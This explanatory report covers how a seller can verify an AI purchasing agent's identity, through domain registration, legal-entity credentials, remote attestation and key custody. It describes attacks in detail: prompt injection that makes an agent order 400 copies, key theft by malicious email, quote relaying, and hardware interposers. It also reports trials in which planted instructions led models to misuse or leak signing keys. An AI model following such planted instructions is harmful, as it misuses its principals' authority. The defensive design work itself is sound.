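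A false LEI could do more harm than a false display name. Courtney and colleagues expect independent services to score agents, giving a higher identity score to registrations with an LEI and combining the records of all registrations that share one. If nobody checks the LEI, the impostor can benefit from Harbour Books' good record and have its own unpaid invoices counted against Harbour Books.

Lyle Press can avoid this by attributing each field to whoever vouched for it. The log entry supports "the registration authority says this key belongs to harbourbooks-orders.example", but for the display name it supports only "the applicant says this is Harbour Books' agent".

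The version number is also the operator's own statement. Courtney and colleagues require a new registration after every software change, but the operator has to report the change. Their mechanisms show "which version was declared and when", and they leave evidence about the running code to future work. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, described ANS as a way to verify an agent's permissions and whether its code remains unchanged, but the April draft provides no such check of the code. Its monitors compare DNS records and metadata files with the log, and an operator could replace the model without changing those records or files.

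Agent Name Service (ANS) became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026, with seven specification documents and eleven supporting organisations. The project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, makes more cautious claims than the June announcement. It describes the specifications as drafts and leaves the application to control what an agent may do.

### Starting from the company instead of the domain

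The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the LEI system, has a design that starts with the company. In *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, Kech (2026) argues that the law already assigns responsibility for what agents do, but that businesses lack a fast way to prove which organisation is behind an agent and who authorised it. Kech is GLEIF's chief executive, so he has an interest in the answer, but he describes Lyle Press's problem accurately.

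The proposed answer is the verifiable LEI, or vLEI, a signed credential that a company holds under its own key. To use Harbour Books' vLEI, the impostor would need the shop's private key as well as its LEI code. Hood's *AGTP-LEI* describes a chain that leads from the legal entity through human officers to the agent. GLEIF, the trust anchor, accredits Qualified vLEI Issuers, which issue credentials to companies. *AGTP-LEI* also lists credentials for the roles people hold in a company or in their dealings with it. According to Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*, the vLEI can confirm both the organisation and the authority of the individual acting for it.

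Several parties check the name, and the verifier usually has no direct contact with any of them. An LEI issuer compares the company's details with a business register, but another firm may have collected those details. Macdonald (2026) reports in *GLEIF appoints eMudhra Validation Agent to strengthen corporate identity trust* that eMudhra, a certification company, will use its existing customer checks to help organisations obtain and keep LEIs. This saves a company from proving the same facts twice, but a mistake in eMudhra's original check could carry over into the company's LEI record.

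The company itself makes the last link in the chain. GLEIF can establish that Harbour Books exists and that a certain director represents it, but the director decides which key belongs to the purchasing agent. Lyle Press can accept the director's statement about the key quite safely, because Harbour Books must answer for the resulting orders if the key is wrong. A statement about the agent's model has no such safeguard, since Harbour Books might gain from naming a better model than the one it uses.

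The main practical obstacle for a bookshop is that it probably has no LEI, because regulators have required them mainly from companies that trade in financial markets. Using LEIs for agents is also still at the proposal stage. In its August discussion paper, GLEIF (2026) explores how LEIs and vLEIs "could contribute" to agent payments.

### Passports and trust levels

The credential in Sharif's framework is the agent passport, a document that contains the agent's name, version, public key, issuer and trust level. The issuer signs all of these fields. It can be the agent itself, its company, a federation of companies or a public service.

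The trust levels run from L0 to L4. An agent at L0 normally has only a passport it signed itself, and may have no cryptographic identity at all. At L1 another issuer has signed the passport, though Sharif assumes no further vetting. At L2 that issuer is on the verifier's list of trusted issuers. L3 adds a check of the code's origin and an automated security scan, and L4 adds a manual audit.

The step from L1 to L2 involves no new check of the agent. Suppose an issuer signs a passport for "Harbour Books purchasing agent" without investigating the name. The passport is at L1. If Lyle Press adds the issuer to its list, perhaps because a different customer uses that issuer, the passport rises to L2 even though nobody has investigated the name. Sharif recommends L2 for most production use.

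L2 also depends on the verifier's list, which an issuer can't know when it signs, yet Sharif's sample passport includes "L2" as a signed field. Lyle Press would have to work out for itself whether a passport meets L2, and ask each issuer what it checks before adding that issuer to its list. L3 and L4 do require real checks, but these concern the software's origin and security, so a carefully audited program can still belong to somebody other than Harbour Books.

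| Design | What somebody checks | Who checks it | Trust anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | Control of a domain, and sometimes the organisation | A registration authority | Public issuers for the domain, a private issuer for the versioned name, and the log's own key |
| vLEI | The company's existence and its representatives' authority | LEI issuers and Qualified vLEI Issuers | GLEIF |
| Sharif's passports | Nothing fixed at L1 and L2, code origin and security at L3 and L4 | Whichever issuer signs the passport | The issuers each verifier accepts |

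For an order on credit, the vLEI comes closest to what Lyle Press needs. Control of a domain is enough if the customer has paid, or if Lyle Press already knows the shop's domain. Passports might serve either purpose, depending on the issuer. A company could also combine the designs and close the gap in the April draft by having an ANS registration authority require a vLEI before it accepts an LEI.

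Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* counts rival drafts from Verisign, Identity Digital and others, and reports that a special IETF session in July 2026 had not led to a working group by early September. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points to the domain industry's commercial interest in the outcome. GoDaddy, where Courtney works, sells domain names, and so do several of the companies behind the rival drafts. This helps to explain why so many of their designs begin with a domain, but it doesn't count against the designs.

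One rival, Groundmark, was founded by Elliot Noss, a former head of the domain company Tucows. It puts the agent's key in the DNS and requires an identity service that confirms details about the operator to disclose how it checked them. With that disclosure, Lyle Press could tell a confirmed company name from a copied one. The other designs would benefit from requiring the same disclosure for each field.

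### When an issuer certifies the wrong key

If the issuer certifies the impostor's key for harbourbooks.example itself, by mistake or because someone has broken into its systems, every check in the chain succeeds. Dozens of public issuers can certify almost any domain, so the shop is exposed to errors by companies it has never heard of. A domain's owner can publish a DNS record listing the issuers it permits, but this restrains only issuers that follow the rules.

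Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed after a series of such failures, makes wrongly issued certificates visible. An issuer submits a certificate's contents to public logs before issuing it. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to publish the entry, usually within a day. Chrome and Safari have rejected public certificates without such timestamps since 2018, and Firefox since 2025. Harbour Books, or a service acting for it, can search the logs for its domain and ask the issuer to withdraw any certificate it didn't request.

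The logs do not prevent a certificate from being issued to an impostor. A log accepts a certificate without checking whether the applicant was entitled to it, and an impostor can use the certificate as soon as they receive it. Detecting the mistake requires someone who reads the logs and knows which certificates are genuine.

Even an expert can miss a log entry. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian issuer, created twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in early September 2025, after outsiders had pointed them out. Cloudflare runs a transparency log and an alert service for new certificates. It admitted that its alerts hadn't covered certificates for IP addresses, and that it had received too many alerts to follow up properly.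 Fina described the certificates as internal tests and said that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, while Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not, so a user's risk depended on which trust anchors their software contained.

These logs protect agents less than they protect people, because most software outside browsers doesn't check for the timestamps. If an attacker took control of an issuer and kept a certificate out of the logs, Chrome would reject the certificate, but Lyle Press's order system might well accept it when fetching a key directory. The operator of a verifier should find out whether its software checks for the timestamps.

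Certificate Transparency also doesn't cover private issuers, such as the one that signs versioned names in ANS. The ANS log fills this gap, but only for verifiers at the Gold tier. If the private issuer signed a certificate for the impostor without registering it, a verifier that checked only the certificate would accept it, but one that required proof of a log entry would reject it. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that the same company may run both the registration authority and the log, and could then enter a false registration with no independent check. They propose publishing the log's digest on an outside ledger. This would reveal whether the company later changed its records, but not whether an entry was false when it was made.

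## Identifying a running agent without asking it

An issuer can check a domain or a company, but when it names the program behind a key, it is usually repeating the operator's description. Better evidence has to come from something that can inspect the program without relying on its answers. The loader, which is the software every computer uses to load a program before it runs, could provide this evidence by recording exactly what it loaded.

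### The program loader

Lampson and colleagues built this into their 1992 system. Suppose Harbour Books' purchasing program is P and its server is A. When somebody asks A to run P, the following happens:

1. A creates a new process and copies the program file into it.
2. A computes the digest D of the program text.
3. A looks for a certificate for D ⇒ P from an authority it accepts.
4. If it finds one, A gives the process the right to speak for a principal written "A as P", and starts it.

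The program takes no part in these steps. Different code has a different digest, whatever name it displays. A can run a program that has no certificate as "A as unknown", with only the permissions its owner has granted to unknown programs.

Lampson and colleagues define "(A as P) says m" as "A says (P says m)". Lyle Press therefore gets A's report about P, and A could be mistaken or lying. Lampson and colleagues accept that anyone who trusts A to run P must also trust A not to lie about running it. That trust is easy for Harbour Books, which chose the server, but harder for Lyle Press, because the operator could modify the loader to report D no matter what it had loaded.

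Something must also identify the loader. In the 1992 system, each machine had a permanent private key, and an administrator certified the matching public key at installation. When the machine started, its boot code checked the operating system's digest and created a new key pair. It signed a statement that the new public key spoke for "this machine as this operating system", and gave the operating system the new private key. The hardware then had to hide the permanent key until the next reset so that one operating system couldn't impersonate any other. Modern protected processors work in much the same way.

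### SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming running programs, known as workloads. Harbour Books' agent might be named spiffe://harbourbooks.example/purchasing. SPIRE, which implements the standard, has a central server and a helper program on each machine. The helper is called an agent, but it is ordinary system software with no AI model.

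SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a workload gets its credentials on a machine rented from Amazon. For the purchasing agent, the steps would be:

1. Harbour Books' administrator registers the agent. As SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* explains, the entry contains the name, the properties a process must have to receive it (called selectors), and a parent identifier, which ties the entry to particular machines.
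2. The helper starts, gets a document from Amazon that identifies the machine, and sends it to the SPIRE server. The server checks the document with Amazon and gives the helper credentials of its own.
3. The server sends the helper the entries for that machine. The helper requests a certificate for each entry, and the server signs it.
4. The purchasing agent starts, connects to a local socket and asks for its credentials.
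5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling. It then looks up the process's properties, such as its user account and file path. Evertrust, a certificate management company, adds that these can include a hash of the program file or the digest of its container image.
6. The helper compares the properties with the selectors and returns the matching identity document, along with its private key.

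The keys are short-lived, and SPIRE replaces them automatically.

According to the SPIFFE specification, a workload can request a certificate without knowing its own identity or holding an authentication token. The request is an empty message, and the reply supplies the workload's name, certificate and private key. Implementations must not require workloads to authenticate themselves directly, and must identify them without their participation. For JSON Web Tokens, a workload may request a particular name, but only one it is already entitled to.

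The IETF draft *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (July 2026), which addresses the same problem, requires each workload to know its own identifier before two workloads can authenticate each other. This is compatible with SPIFFE, because a SPIFFE workload learns its identifier from the reply.

The identification is only as reliable as the selectors. If the entry requires only a certain user account, every program running under that account can collect the purchasing agent's key. This matters for AI agents that can run shell commands, because a command normally runs under the agent's account. An attacker could use prompt injection to start a small program that requests the key and sends it elsewhere. Requiring the program file to match a known hash would stop this program, but the administrator would have to update the entry with every release. SPIFFE also assumes, but does not provide, enough isolation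 to prevent one workload from stealing another's credentials.

SPIFFE requires the endpoint to reject any request for credentials that lacks a fixed metadata field. This helps agents that fetch web pages, because a page that tricks the agent into fetching a local address can't obtain a key that way unless the attacker also controls the request's metadata.

A SPIFFE name also doesn't identify a single running copy, since one workload may consist of many copies. Two copies of the purchasing agent that match the same entry on the same machine get the same stored document, including the private key.

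SPIRE works well inside Harbour Books, where it stops one program from taking another's name, but it helps Lyle Press less. Lyle Press can import Harbour Books' root keys and check the certificate, but Harbour Books' operator runs the server, writes the entries and controls the machines. If the operator registers a different program as "purchasing", SPIRE will issue a valid certificate for it. Lyle Press would learn that Harbour Books' infrastructure assigned the name, which is better than the agent choosing it, but would still have to take the operator's word for which software is running.

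### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets Lyle Press rely on a processor's manufacturer instead of the operator's loader. It requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolate a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer running on a real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator's system software never has, so the operator should be unable to read or alter the agent while running it.

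Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define the roles:

- The Attester produces evidence about itself. Here this is the machine running the agent.
- The Endorser vouches for the Attester's ability to produce honest evidence. This is usually the manufacturer.
- The Reference Value Provider supplies the measurements that acceptable software should produce.
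- The Verifier compares the evidence with those measurements and with its own policy, and issues a result.
- The Relying Party uses the result to make a decision. This is Lyle Press.

"Appraiser" is a clearer name for the RATS Verifier because Lyle Press is a verifier in the ordinary sense. Lyle Press can also do the appraisal itself.

Inside the Attester, each layer measures the next before starting it. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure an application. Birkholz and colleagues note that claims about a layer are normally "not self-asserted", because the layer below makes them. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the appraiser has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it.

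For the purchasing agent, attestation could work like this:

1. The processor starts the protected virtual machine and records a measurement M, a hash of the software it loads.
2. The agent's software generates a key pair inside the virtual machine. The private key sk stays there, and the public key is K.
3. Lyle Press sends an unpredictable single-use number n, called a nonce.
4. The software asks the hardware for a report and supplies K and n. The hardware adds M and the version numbers T of its own firmware, and the platform signs everything with an attestation key, ak.
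5. The appraiser checks the signed report, called a quote.
6. The agent signs its orders with sk.

The quote has this form:

Q = Sign(ak, (M, T, H(K, n)))

TDX leaves 64 bytes of the report for the software to fill. According to IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), this space can hold a nonce, a public key, or a hash of something longer. A 32-byte Ed25519 key and a 32-byte nonce would fill it exactly. Intel lists four checks for the appraiser: the signature leads back to Intel's certificate, the platform's components are at an acceptable version, the measurements match expected values, and the 64 bytes contain the expected key or nonce.

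### What the quote must contain

An order doesn't include a measurement. It has a signature under K, and Lyle Press can connect this to the software only through the quote. For the order to inherit the attestation, the quote must establish all of the following:

- The measurement M covers the software that creates the private key and decides what to sign with it.
- K is the same key that verifies the order.
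- The nonce is the one Lyle Press or its appraiser has just sent, which prevents somebody from reusing last month's quote.
- The private key was generated inside the protected area and can't leave it. The quote can include a signed statement of this, or the appraiser can establish it by reading the measured code.
- The firmware versions T don't include any with known flaws.

The "speaks for" logic shows how these parts fit together. Write C for the processor, AK for its public attestation key, and D for the program digest in the measurement:

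1. AK ⇒ C, from the manufacturer's certificate.
2. C ⇒ (C as D), a general rule for roles.
3. AK says (K ⇒ (C as D)), from the quote.
4. K ⇒ (C as D), by the handoff rule P11.
5. K says m, from the signature on the order.
6. (C as D) says m, by P8.

An appraiser that doesn't compare the keys has no line 3, which allows an attack described by Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026) in *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)*. An operator runs the approved agent in a protected virtual machine and obtains a genuine quote. The operator then signs orders on an ordinary laptop, with a key that was never in the virtual machine. If Lyle Press checks the quote and the signature separately, it finds both valid. Reddy and colleagues call this key substitution, a name also used for an unrelated attack that computes a new key to fit an old signature.

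The proposed remedy is a token, signed with the attestation key, that must contain the nonce, the public key and at least one attribute of that key, such as whether software can extract it or whether it was ever extractable. The appraiser compares the public key in the token with the one in the certificate request or TLS connection. It also needs the signature on the request or the TLS handshake as proof that the sender can use the matching private key. The proposal is an individual draft without the backing of a working group.

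Harbour Books doesn't appear in any of the six lines. If the purchasing program is publicly available, the impostor can rent a TDX server, run an exact copy and get an identical measurement. Attestation would correctly show that the impostor is running the approved program. Birkholz and colleagues give a similar example, in which a company wants to admit only the healthy laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Lyle Press still needs a certificate for K ⇒ Harbour, and its key must match the one in the quote.

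Lyle Press also needs to know which program D identifies. If Harbour Books, the operator, supplies the reference value, Lyle Press still has to take its word that D identifies the purchasing program, although Harbour Books can't change the program later without changing D. An outside auditor could examine the code and publish its digest. If the code is public and anyone can rebuild the identical file from it, Lyle Press can compute D itself.

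The appraiser may work for either side. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the agent sends its evidence to an appraiser, gets a signed result, and shows that result to many sellers. In the background-check model, Lyle Press receives the evidence and forwards it to an appraiser it has chosen. The passport model is more convenient, but Lyle Press should find out who runs the appraiser, because relying on Harbour Books' own appraiser would again mean trusting Harbour Books to be honest.

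A nonce shows that the quote is recent, but the measurement inside it may be much older. For example, the processor may have measured the software at launch in March and signed that value in June. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that the Attester's state can change immediately after it produces evidence. If an intruder exploits a bug in the running agent an hour after launch, the next quote will contain the same measurement M.

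### What a measurement covers in an AI agent

A conventional program's behaviour depends largely on its code, but an AI agent's behaviour also depends on its model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), its tools, and whatever it has read so far. The launch measurement covers the software that the processor loads at the start, while the weights are usually in a separate file that the software reads afterwards. To cover the weights too, the developer can put their digest into the measured code and have that code reject any file that doesn't match. The same method works for the prompt and the tool list.

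| Part of the agent | How a measurement can cover it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | The processor hashes it at launch | Code the agent downloads later |
| Model weights | Measured code checks the file's digest | Weights on somebody else's server |
| System prompt | Measured code contains it or checks its digest | Text the program adds during a session |
| Tool list | Measured code contains it or checks its digest | What a remote tool does when the agent calls it |
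| Conversation, memory and retrieved text | A launch measurement can't include them | All of their effects on the agent |

Many agents don't run their own model but send each prompt to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The measurement on Harbour Books' server then covers the program that sends the prompts but not the model, which appears only as a name in the request. For an outsider to identify the weights, the model company would have to attest its own servers and connect that evidence to each reply.

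If the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the appraiser needs evidence for that chip too. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode extends the protected area to the GPU, which produces its own attestation report. The appraiser also has to check that both reports come from the same machine.

Two copies of an agent can have the same measurements and act differently, even when every fixed part is measured. Suppose one copy reads Lyle Press's normal catalogue and orders 40 books, while the other reads a page with the hidden instruction "the customer has approved 400 copies" and orders 400. Both have the same code, weights, prompt and tools, so their quotes contain the same M, and both orders are valid. A measurement taken at launch also wouldn't reflect later changes to an agent's own files, such as Ash's deletion of its memory in *Agents of Chaos*.

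The measured program could hash everything the model reads and include that hash in each signed order. An investigator with the original text could then confirm what the agent had read before ordering 400 copies. Lyle Press could use the hash to decide whether to ship only if it also received the text and could judge its effect on the model.

A digest identifies a model's weights but does not show how well the model behaves. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) reviews systems that address this gap by having protected hardware sign a "property card" recording the model's performance, fairness or safety metrics. Such a card can show that certain weights got a certain score, which is more useful to a buyer than a hash alone. But the score applies only to the inputs used in the test, and an attacker will choose others.

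### The cost of attested inference

Protecting a model in this way now slows it only slightly. Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran language models on a server with eight B200 GPUs for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, changing only whether protection was on or off. On a well-configured system, protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 percent. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 1.5 percent on four GPUs and 3 percent on eight. Training on eight GPUs lost more, 10 to 13 percent.

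Standard software did much worse, losing 30 to 40 percent in some configurations. Asad and Grunseid traced the loss to communication with the GPU, since the GPU's calculations are no slower under protection. Each command to the GPU passes through an encrypted channel and takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a synthetic test, generating one token required 181 commands and took 2.41 times as long with protection on. When the software recorded the commands once and submitted them as a single unit, generating the token took only 1.04 times as long.

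Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of service. They assumed the hardware was secure and didn't measure how long attestation takes. But other results are similar. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead below 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

*EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a system for protecting AI workloads on both kinds of processor, measured about 1.18 seconds to attest the virtual machine, an H200 GPU and the application. This was about 1.27 percent longer than attesting the virtual machine and GPU alone. Attestation would add little delay for an agent that attests its key once and signs orders with it all day.

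### Relaying a genuine quote

An attacker without a protected machine can try to pass off another machine's evidence as its own. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a proposal for attesting client applications, describes the simplest version, in which a compromised application forwards the attestation request to a legitimate machine. Suppose Lyle Press sends the impostor a nonce. The impostor forwards it to Harbour Books' genuine agent, which returns a quote, and then sends that quote to Lyle Press. The quote contains the correct measurement and nonce, but it describes a different computer from the one Lyle Press is connected to.

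Researchers have found attacks of this kind on attested TLS, a group of protocols that combine attestation with an encrypted connection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) summarises one version, in which the attacker connects to the genuine machine, then reuses the session data from that machine's report in its own connection to the client. The attacker can then read both connections unnoticed. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes the general result, in which the client sends a secret to a receiver the attacker can read while the genuine service does the expected work in the background. Because the client gets correct answers, it has no reason to suspect an attack.

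Protocols that put only a nonce in the quote are vulnerable. Stronger ones also include data such as the server's certificate, and according to *TEE Anchor* an attacker then needs the matching private key or the attestation key. Signed orders are protected in the same way if the quote contains K, because the impostor can forward the quote to Lyle Press but can't sign an order under K. The impostor could still try to get the genuine agent to sign something useful, which is another reason for each order to name its recipient and context.

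### Attacks on the hardware in 2025

The stronger protocols assume that nobody can extract keys from a protected processor. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that undermine this assumption when an attacker can open the server. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, which current servers use.

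For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier estimate for such equipment was around $170,000. The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. While the machine signed a quote, the researchers watched encrypted values pass to and from memory and matched them to entries in a lookup table that the signing code used. From a single signing operation, they recovered the secret number behind the signature a few bits at a time and used it to derive the private key.

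The researchers extracted the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation keys, even though the machine was fully updated by Intel's own assessment. With it, they could sign a quote containing any measurement they liked, for software running without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer while running AI workloads outside any TEE. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, inside a protected virtual machine. An agent's own signing key could be exposed in the same way.

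The attacker has to control the operating system and have physical access to the machine. Both are hard for an outsider to get, but an operator who owns the server already has them, and Lyle Press wanted to avoid relying on the operator's word. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says that data centre maintenance staff and government agencies could also carry out the attack, and that it leaves no trace.

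Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect the attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

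The weakness is partly a tradeoff for having enough protected memory to run AI. Intel's earlier design for personal computers had stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes, while a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs 16 gigabytes. The server design raised the limit to a terabyte but gave up some of the protection.

The available remedy is to check where the processor is. Intel tells those who rely on attestation to understand how each platform is physically protected, and says that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the machines' certificates. *TEE Anchor* proposes that a trustworthy organisation endorse its own machines, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing location checks or lists of approved processors. Lyle Press would then accept a quote only from a processor in, say, a large cloud company's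 data centre. It would have to trust that company to guard the building and supervise its staff, but this may be easier than trusting an unfamiliar bookshop. An agent on a server in the shop's back room would fail the check even if the shop's owner were honest.

A secure building doesn't stop attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracted the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Anyone with that secret can sign a report that a machine is running up-to-date firmware when it isn't. Checking the firmware version therefore isn't enough for these chips, and a cautious appraiser would reject every Milan processor.

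## Who holds the private key

A certificate or an attestation quote connects a public key to Harbour Books or to its software, but this helps Lyle Press only if the right party controls the matching private key. A thief who has copied that key can sign orders that pass every check in the chain. Custody is the arrangement that determines who can use a private key to sign. To judge it, Lyle Press should ask who could have signed a given order, which may include the agent, other programs on the same machine, the operator's staff and a cloud company.

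### Keys the agent can read

The simplest arrangement puts the key in a file that the agent's process reads. Signet, the library that signs tool calls, works this way. According to willamhou, it signs inside the agent's program and keeps its keys in the user's home directory, with permissions that block other user accounts. It normally encrypts the keys but also accepts unencrypted ones for automated systems. Encryption helps if somebody steals the disk, but the running agent needs the decrypted key in memory, and any command the agent runs usually has the same access as the agent.

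Anyone who gains control of such an agent can therefore copy the key and sign orders from another machine. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) reports that in early 2026 a malicious email got private keys out of OpenClaw, the framework used in *Agents of Chaos*, in under five minutes.

Other software on the machine can take the key too. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack that used malicious versions of Nx, a software development tool. The malicious versions collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines and ran AI coding tools already installed there to search for more.

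### Keys held by a separate signer

The operator can run the signer as a separate program, under a different user account or on a different machine, so that the agent can request signatures but has no access to the key. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gateway outside the agent's machine holds the keys, the policy and other secrets, and the agent has no credentials to read or change them.

A separate signer protects the private key only if the agent can't reach the key another way. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, sends every signing request through a policy check, but states that its guarantee doesn't hold if the agent can call the signing functions directly. It also requires the signer to store spending totals where the agent can't write, so that a compromised agent can't reset its own budget.

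The signer also has to identify the program requesting a signature. Ganesan's signer accepts requests only from programs it launched. But most desktop operating systems can't prove which process made a request, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. Ganesan has published a design but hasn't yet built the full system.

A hardware security module generates the private key internally, signs messages submitted to it, and returns only the signatures. Many computers contain a chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), that can do the same. Even the operator can't copy a key made inside such a device, but the operator can submit any message for signing.

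Cloud key services offer this over a network. The cloud company keeps the key in its own hardware and signs for anyone who presents the right access credential. If that credential is in a file the agent can read, a thief can copy the credential and request signatures from elsewhere. Harbour Books would still be better off than if the key were stolen, because it could cancel the credential and keep the key.

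The table compares these arrangements with a key split among three independent parties, any two of whom can sign.

| Custody | Attacker controls the agent | Operator is dishonest or compromised | Attacker controls one signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key the agent can read | Copies the key and signs anything, anywhere | Same | Same, since the agent is the signer |
| Separate process run by the operator | Gets signatures on whatever the policy allows | Copies the key and signs anything | Copies the key and signs anything |
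| Hardware module or cloud key service | Gets signatures on whatever the policy allows | Signs anything while it has access, but can't copy the key | Signs anything, and may extract the key if the hardware itself fails |
| Two of three independent signers | Gets signatures on whatever two signers accept | Can't sign alone with one share | Can't sign alone |

Lyle Press can't tell these arrangements apart from a signature alone, because Verify gives the same result for a key in a text file and a key in a vault. Ganesan proposes that each signature come with an assurance level, derived from evidence about the platform. The levels run from AL0, for keys in ordinary software, through AL2, for keys in dedicated hardware, to AL3, for keys in protected hardware that also isolates the agent's code. Lyle Press could then require AL2 for large orders without understanding every manufacturer's evidence.

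### Valid signatures on unwanted orders

Moving the key out of the agent's reach stops attackers from copying it but not from misusing it. If a hidden instruction on a web page misleads the agent into ordering 400 copies, the request still comes from the right program over the right connection. A signer that checks only the program and the connection will sign the request, so the attacker doesn't need the key. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it.

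Sambrook and Sovio measured how often hostile instructions could get a language model to misuse or reveal a signing key. They gave models tasks such as signing a contract, and put the instructions in the material the models read. In 108 trials, the key was behind the standard interface for hardware modules, with no other protection, and the instructions were meant to get the attacker's file signed. This worked 18 times. In another 36 trials, the key was in an ordinary file and the instructions were to reveal it, which worked 8 times. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 26 of 144 trials, or 18.1 percent.

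With the full set of protections, none of the 144 attacks succeeded. Keeping the key out of ordinary files was enough to stop the 36 attempts to steal it, but stopping the other 108 required checks on what the signer was signing.

These percentages don't predict how often a deployed agent would fail. Sambrook and Sovio told the models to follow all instructions, so that the results would depend on the protections and not on the models' caution. They left a fourth model out of the total because only 1 of 48 attacks succeeded against it. The trials used a software emulator of a TPM, but this matters little for misuse because the attacker never touches the key. The same code passed its functional tests on a real TPM.

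### Building the record from the request

The remedy is for the signer to write the signed record itself, from the request it is about to send. Suppose Harbour Books allows its agent to spend up to 500 euros an order and puts a signing gateway between the agent and Lyle Press:

1. The agent gives the gateway an order for 40 copies at 12 euros. The text also contains a name field and the words "approved by the manager".
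2. The gateway asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's registered name. It ignores the name field and the claim of approval.
3. It opens the connection to Lyle Press and takes the recipient's name from the authenticated connection.
4. It reads the order it is about to send and works out the total, 480 euros. It compares this with the limit, and checks the supplier and delivery address against the shop's lists.
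5. It builds the record, signs it, and sends it with exactly the order it checked.

For 400 copies, the total would be 4,800 euros, and the gateway would refuse at step 4.

| Field in the record | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|
| Agent's name | The operating system and the shop's own registration |
| Owner | The gateway's configuration |
| Recipient | The authenticated connection |
| Title, quantity, price and address | The order being sent |
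| Time | The gateway's clock |
| Policy decision | The gateway's own check |

The agent still chooses the title and quantity, but it no longer states who it is or what it may do. Step 3 follows Ganesan's design, in which the software that runs the agent supplies the destination and the model can't. Web browsers do the same for passkeys, the login keys used instead of passwords. A fake website can't obtain a login for the real one, because the browser reports the site it is actually connected to.

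The gateway has to receive the whole order, because it couldn't determine from a digest alone whether the order was for 40 copies or 400. The gateway also needs a key that no other tool can use. Sambrook and Sovio give the example of an agent that can run shell commands on a machine where ordinary developer tools can use the same hardware key. The agent could get signatures through those tools and avoid every check.

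A policy check can't determine whether anybody wanted a particular order. A misled agent could order 40 copies of the wrong book for 480 euros, and do so every hour. If Harbour Books allows at most three orders a day of up to 500 euros each, it limits the damage to 1,500 euros a day.

A stronger protection is possible if the manager knows the exact order in advance. The manager registers the order's hash with the signer before the agent reads anything from outside, and the signer rejects everything else. This check stopped all 108 attempts to misuse the signer in Sambrook and Sovio's trials, and it takes less than a millisecond. It doesn't help an agent that decides for itself which books to restock, because the order doesn't exist yet when the manager would have to register its hash.

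Sambrook and Sovio also used a second language model to check whether each request matched the user's instructions. When the user had asked for a signature on contract.txt, the model blocked every attempt to substitute appendix_b.txt, but none of 60 attempts to substitute a file named contract_v2_final_approved.txt. They therefore require a person to approve any request that has no registered hash.

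Their experiments show that unregistered requests reach a person, but not that the person would notice a false one. In the attack trials, nobody answered the approval request, so it timed out and counted as a refusal. In the harmless trials, the software approved requests automatically. The manager of Harbour Books might well approve the fortieth request of the day without reading it.

### Autonomous Action Runtime Management

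*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system of this kind. The system intercepts each action before it takes effect, then allows, denies, or modifies it, pauses it for human approval, or defers it until more information is available. Because the system takes earlier actions into account, it can allow an agent to read customer records and to send email, but block an email to an outsider just after the agent has read those records.

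For every action, including refused ones, the system signs a receipt containing:

- the tool, operation, parameters and time
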